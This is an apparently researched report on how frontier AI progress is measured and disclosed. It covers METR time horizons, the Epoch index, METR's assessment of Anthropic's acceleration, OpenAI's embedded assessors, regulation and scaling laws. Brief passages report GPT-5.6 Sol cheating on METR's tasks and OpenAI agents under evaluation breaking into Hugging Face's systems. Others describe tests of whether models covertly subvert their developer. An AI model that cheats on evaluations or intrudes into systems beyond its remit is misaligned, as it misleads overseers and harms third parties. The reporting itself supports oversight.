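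The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the horizons shift but the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task difficulty would change the doubling time, for instance if METR's strongest people attempted its hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

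The public record supports a doubling time of about four months for 2025 and early 2026 fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence of the level any one model has reached. At that pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to nearly five months of progress, so a government that planned to act when models reached, say, a 40-hour horizon could be five months early or late even if it tracked the trend perfectly.

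### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most tests of AI become useless within a few years because models learn to answer nearly everything, and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI gets round this by joining 41 tests together. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, the statistics that lets an examination board compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores:

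*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent. Suppose an older model scores 80 per cent on test A and 20 per cent on test B, while a newer one scores 99 per cent on A and 60 per cent on B. Only test B can still distinguish the newer model from better ones, and the older model's two scores show how much harder B is than A. Chains of overlaps like this link about 200 models.

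The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 at its medium setting 150, as it explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index might therefore hide growth that is speeding up or slowing down in the ways people care about. Epoch AI itself says that assuming a single number for capability is over-simplified.

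Even so, the index is good for spotting a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the other readings. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

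Public measures also miss whatever companies keep to themselves. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes visible when unreleased models are included. Even with a perfect index of public models, an outsider could therefore learn about a speed-up months after it began.

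### Where the measurements fail

To place a model on METR's curve, testers need tasks it fails as well as tasks it passes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. The resulting interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model equals more than a year of progress.

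To measure longer time horizons, METR's January version of its test suite more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Few of the tasks took longer than 16 hours, and METR warned that estimates above that length were unreliable. Timing people on such long tasks is inherently slow and expensive. Timing an expert on a month-long task takes at least a month, during which the leading horizon would grow by about a fifth if it kept doubling every four months.

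Other tests have stopped being useful for different reasons. Leading models had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, about 14 months after its launch. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, turned out to contain tasks whose automatic checks reject correct answers. Such faults are especially misleading when scores are high. If a tenth of the tasks can't be marked correct, scores will level off at around 90 per cent, and an observer may conclude that progress has stalled.

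A new measure can miss more than the one it replaces. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. thezvi welcomed the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although nearly three years separate them. Over those years METR's horizon rose about a hundredfold, from under four minutes to roughly six hours, mostly through better post-training, and a regulator who relied on perplexity alone would have missed the increase.

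METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new round of results that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Results were much weaker on work that called for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

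These results bear on an older complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin repeats METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. He adds that METR measured how long humans take using a small, biased sample of its peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people.

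This goes too far for monitoring. Some of the capabilities that worry governments, such as breaking into computers, involve tasks where success is easy to check, and there the horizon comes close to measuring the capability itself. But a clumsy attempt at a real intrusion can alert the defenders, so a horizon measured on tasks where mistakes matter less may overstate what a model could do to a well-defended target.

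Records of everyday work suggest how much the tidiness of test tasks matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam calculates from this kind of data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works much faster than the capable newcomers it timed. Messier tasks may explain the rest, though employees also choose which tasks to give agents, and may give them harder ones as the agents improve. Naam treats the gap as proof that the charts are wrong, but it may be safer to read them as showing what models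 can do when someone has set the problem up well, as a determined attacker would try to do.

None of these numbers measures propensity, since a model that would sabotage its employer could have the same horizon as one that would not. Propensity has affected METR's results once, by making a horizon harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and its horizon came out at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of growth at the trend rate. The model's tendency to cheat was probably more useful to know than its horizon, but the chart would not have revealed it.

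### How quickly a report goes out of date

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a period of *T* months. The table applies this to three reporting schedules.

| Doubling time | Growth between annual reports | Between half-yearly reports | Between quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
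| 89 days | 17-fold | 4.1-fold | 2-fold |

The International AI Safety Report began as an annual assessment but added interim updates because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly cycle.

The table understates how outdated the reports become, because it assumes that their evidence is current on the day they appear. If the evidence is already three months old at publication, it will be 15 months old when the next annual report is due, and at a four-month doubling time the horizon will have grown more than 13-fold. With quarterly reports and the same delay, the evidence is at most six months old and the growth is 2.8-fold. Measurement adds further delay. METR warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, that limited staff time may delay the measurement of a new model or cause METR to skip it.

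An eightfold longer horizon doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, but growth that fast can reduce warning time if models cross an important level between two reports. Suppose officials decide that a certain horizon calls for new safeguards, and the annual report finds the best model at a quarter of it. At one doubling every four months, models would reach that level in eight months, four months before the next report. Officials could avoid this problem by publishing the trend along with the current value and setting in advance a date for acting, as long as the trend held.

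### Did forecasters anticipate the pace?

In 2025, progress was slower than the boldest forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR did not measure a horizon above eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6, six months later.

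The best-known forecast of the period is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. A commenter in tdo's thread observed that one of its curves reached an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85 per cent by the end of August, while the actual figure was about 75. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later graded its predictions and found that progress had been slower than forecast. METR's 80 per cent horizon reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so the curve was only perhaps half a year ahead of events.

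The forecasts for 2026 mostly missed in the opposite direction, by being too low. On 14 January Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She had extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5 and added a little in case the recent acceleration was real. By 5 March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach 24 hours in June and about 68 hours in December. The same calculation from the bottom of METR's interval for that model gives 30 hours in December, which is inside her range, so her forecast could still hold if the 12-hour measurement was too high.

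The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80 per cent horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes by May, so the forecast implied growth of only about a tenth over the remaining seven months. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would more than triple in that time. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours, which would already exceed the December forecast. The median dates for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later.

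The largest forecasting error concerned what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters for monitoring because overseers often read that reasoning to see what a model is doing. An earlier study, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for such work could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning) puts the horizon of OpenAI's September 2026 model between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the tasks. Even if the true figure is 8 minutes, the model passed the 2028 level more than a year early, and the middle of the range is close to the level predicted for 2030.

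Forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 after METR reported that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that the AI Futures Project was among them, and estimates that the speed-up came several months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. That scenario had overestimated how fast time horizons would grow in 2025, but by that estimate it underestimated how soon AI would speed up research a year later.

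Leaving aside reasoning without written steps, these horizon forecasts were off by roughly half a year in either direction. People who expected a break from the trend in 2025 were too early, and those who expected the older, slower trend to continue in 2026 were probably too late. An error of that size would do little harm to a government with two years to prepare, provided it started early enough. But the error is longer than a three-month safety review, so a reviewer who waited until the forecast date to start could find that the models had already passed the critical level.

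## Evidence from inside the companies

In November 2026, forecasters shortened their timelines in response to an acceleration that had begun about a year earlier. Outsiders learned of it late because most of the evidence was inside the companies. They could not see how unreleased models scored, how much computing power went into training, or how much of the research was done by AI.

### What outsiders cannot see

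METR's assessment of Anthropic, which brought the acceleration to light, drew on models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August in a risk report, one of its periodic assessments of the dangers of its own systems. It had no plans to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders apparently learned of the other two only from METR on 5 November, perhaps as much as three months after Anthropic finished training Model 3.

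Unreleased models account for the difference between two estimates of the speed-up. In the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the document on safety and testing that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR arrived at 1.9 because it also had scores for newer, unreleased models. Even outsiders who have the same model as the company may underestimate what it does there. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, points out that companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than other users have.

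Data on the computing power used for training would help outsiders work out why scores are rising. If progress accelerates because a company is adding chips faster, the acceleration will last only as long as the company can keep doing so, but if AI is doing more of the research, the acceleration may reinforce itself.

Secrecy also delays the discovery of failed safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, the classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned of this fifteen months after it began.

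### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. In August, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This share is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of her week writing code, and AI takes over all of it instantly. She now does a week's work in three-quarters of a week, so she is a third faster, although AI writes 100 per cent of her code. That share cannot rise further, even if AI later designs her experiments too.

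According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which may be biased in Claude's favour. If the company changes the rating model, the index could change even if the work has not. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi also quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027. Such projections depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August values reaches 50 per cent in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same values reaches it in October 2026.

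Answers to staff surveys are hard to trust, even though they come from the people who should know. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

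That research included a randomised trial, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on mature open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and modify). They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

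The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what programmers believed and what the trial measured may remain. METR could in principle have checked by repeating the trial with each new generation of models, but the method stopped working as the models improved. A programmer who submits a task to such a trial risks having to do it without AI, so programmers began to hold back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she withholds the first five, the trial will show no effect. To get an unbiased result, researchers now have to persuade programmers to submit the tasks where AI helps most and to do some of them without it.

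### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined several of these instruments with data that no outsider had seen. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and the company's forecasts for a future model. They also saw how much Anthropic spends on running AI agents, which is similar to the figure that Cunningham and colleagues had looked for in public sources and not found. They interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance. According to thezvi, who quotes much of the report, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

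The central measurement is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that the company made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it assumes one method of analysis. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method. Two years of earlier progress would take almost 22 months at 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, and about eight months at 2.9.

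The baseline is one reason for caution, because METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In an invented example, the index rises by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. Compared with a more normal earlier rate of 13, the later rate is only about 1.5 times as fast. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may have been slower. Developers may also have trained their models too closely to the tests.

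Drawing on more than the index, most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team. People with a strong record in this field had guessed too low from public evidence. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

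The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. But METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Better human ideas or a bigger research team could also have contributed, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

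Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though they described "signs of life", according to the Utah news outlet KSL. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no good evidence of any. METR was not confident in this finding because its understanding had changed several times as more detailed data came in. A team that had stopped after a month might therefore have reported something different.

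### Do the staff polls fit the measured speed-up?

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports this figure as the average, and EconoTimes as the highest estimate. METR gave the polls little weight because employees had answered without much thought, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

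Cotra (2026) nevertheless argues, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that doubling overall progress would require a gain of about this size. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Progress in capability comes from training compute and better software. For overall progress to become twice as fast while computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, which would follow if software had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Given the uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

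Like Davidson and Houlden, she then gives researchers' work and computing power for experiments equal weight, so that

*speed-up in software progress = √(speed-up in researchers' work).*

Researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more effort.

Her figure is close to the 12 in the polls, but the agreement depends heavily on assuming that people and experiments matter equally. For a threefold speed-up in software, researchers would have to be only about 5 times as fast if their work had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, but 27 times as fast if it had a weight of one-third. Nobody outside the companies knows the weight. The experiments with random computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed would be one way to find it.

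Even a true twelvefold gain in productivity would not show that the process can sustain itself. Under the main assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, that would have required productivity to rise nearly twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported such a gain only with a later model, which is presumably stronger and would therefore have to meet a higher threshold. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year thus needs the further premise that the gains will keep compounding.

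### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR's work also allowed a comparison between Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public risk report of August 2026, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

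The public sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate but would still have misled readers, because "not yet" 2 could mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. In an updated version of its review, METR noted that the February report also relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

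The exact number matters because Anthropic attaches consequences to it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

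The available measurements cannot settle whether Anthropic's threshold has been reached. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be well below the threshold or well above it. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow. The ratio under Anthropic's rule could therefore be lower than METR's. A company that wants to act in time would do better to set its threshold at the lower end of the interval, or to act once it can no longer rule out that the threshold has been reached. Yudkowsky's complaint that every sign of AGI is open to dispute applies here in a mild form, since Anthropic chose its threshold in advance but people still disagree about whether it has been reached.

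METR's review also came 16 weeks after 15 July, the date the August report refers to, and Anthropic finished training two more models in the meantime. METR judged the risk to be low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and that judgment may or may not hold for their successors.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered capability and the pace of research, but included little about propensity, meaning how the models tend to behave. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, announced on 16 November 2026, are mostly about propensity. They followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

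thezvi sets out what each of the four assessors will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time, access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | One training run at first; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
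| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of behaviour after post-training | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's assignment bears most directly on what advanced systems will do. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim is the most useful for monitoring because a model doing real work inside the company has less reason to suspect a test. If the logs of that work are complete, they are better evidence of how the model usually behaves than a laboratory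 exercise.

The terms of publication restrict what Apollo can disclose. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This would be of some use to readers, who would know that information was missing but not what it was.

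Several critics think this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to contact them. thezvi adds that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, all of whom regard the announcement as a retreat from the pledge.

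OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to more people. It also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and several technology companies, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The programme may well meet the accord's request for independent assessments of safety controls, but it doesn't fulfil a promise of access like an employee's. An employee can search the company's records without stating in advance what she is looking for, and can ask colleagues what has gone wrong lately. METR had proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent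 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than what METR had proposed.

Even with better access, assessors would have difficulty reading what a large AI company records. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days in all at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An assessor in this position may miss the decisive log entry despite having access to it. Having four months and the larger team that Apollo plans should help, but the records will also grow as OpenAI runs more agents.

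### What the law requires

Most of this disclosure was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law's one provision on internal deployment requires developers to send the same office non-public summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

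New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a rough view of the computing power used in training. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 arithmetic operations, or after the company learns that it will. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it applies less strongly to a model that stays inside an American company.

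None of these three laws requires a developer to publish how fast its unreleased models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI. A quarterly summary to a California office could include these figures if the developer considered them relevant to catastrophic risk. At the pace METR measured, one quarter would bring about as much progress as half a year did at Anthropic's earlier rate.

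Other branches of law have sometimes revealed more. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies must warn investors of material risks in such filings and are liable for misleading statements. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. Litigation can force a company to hand over internal records that no assessor was allowed to see, but it usually takes years, so it is better suited to establishing what happened than to giving warning.

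### The case for secrecy

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR concluded that the public must rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

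Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to replicate it and so worsen the risks that concern METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy.

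His argument is serious because if one technique accounts for much of the acceleration, publishing it could let every competitor speed up, leaving everyone with less warning. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, as McCandlish also acknowledged, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for profit. The argument also applies better to some details than to others. A recipe for faster training would help a rival directly, while the share of the company's computing power that goes to AI agents would help much less, although competitors might still use it to decide where to invest.

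METR's independence offers some reassurance. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also published findings that were uncomfortable for Anthropic, including that the August report understated the acceleration. But METR needs the companies' permission to do such work again, and a team of two and a half full-time staff can make mistakes that nobody else is in a position to catch. METR's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read the same documents differently.

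Anthropic could get a second reading without publishing the full report. It could show the report to another independent group under the same confidentiality terms, or to government specialists, and let them state publicly whether they agree. The reviewers would learn the technique and might leak it, but the risk would be far lower than with publication. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report, an idea he credits to Kelsey Piper. A committee with the unredacted text could question METR and the company about it in private. But one of Anthropic's recent models came only a few weeks after another, and a committee could not easily act that quickly unless it had already arranged for staff who could understand the report.

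## Scaling experiments: predicting what a model will be able to do

If developers could forecast a model's abilities before training it, instead of testing for them afterward, they would have months more to prepare safeguards, or could decide not to train it at all. They can already forecast one number well, the error a model makes when it predicts text. Researchers have spent several years trying to work out how this error relates to particular skills.

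### Scaling laws

The scaling law in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has three fitted constants:

*L = a × C^b + c*

*L* is the loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and *C* is the computing power used in training. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the error that remains however much computing power a developer uses, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. If *b* is −0.05, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the first term by 11 per cent, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by 29 per cent.

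Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a fuller version to put models of different proportions on one scale:

*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Enlarging the model without adding text reduces only the second term, so the gains shrink toward zero.

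Loss falls smoothly because it is an average over a huge number of predictions, and any one skill affects very few of them. A model could go from failing at three-digit addition to doing it almost perfectly without visibly changing the average. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) were the first to fully describe this contrast between smooth loss and abrupt changes in individual skills, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They compare it to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. The table shows their three examples.

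| Task and models | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The addition result is less sudden than it looks, because GPT-3 had no versions between 13 and 175 billion parameters that could show what happened in between. The programming result is smaller but harder to explain away. Doubling the model's size doubled its success rate, after a hundredfold increase had made very little difference.

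Ganguli and colleagues argue that this combination speeds up development and makes it harder to monitor. Companies invest with confidence because they can calculate how much a bigger budget will reduce the loss, but they cannot predict which skills the model will gain or whether some of them will be harmful.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance up to a certain scale and then rose well above chance. One case was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at full size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with three times as many parameters, later passed without any major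 change of design, so even GPT-3's own developers had misjudged what the skill required.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps in performance. On six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well as the score, and the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they could not use this to explain why the scores jumped or to predict the scale at which they would jump.

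Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned the suspicion into a general challenge. If a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the score counts only fully correct answers, then

*chance of success = p^n*

when mistakes are independent. With 20 steps, raising per-step accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent lifts the chance of success from about 12 per cent to about 67 per cent.

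| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

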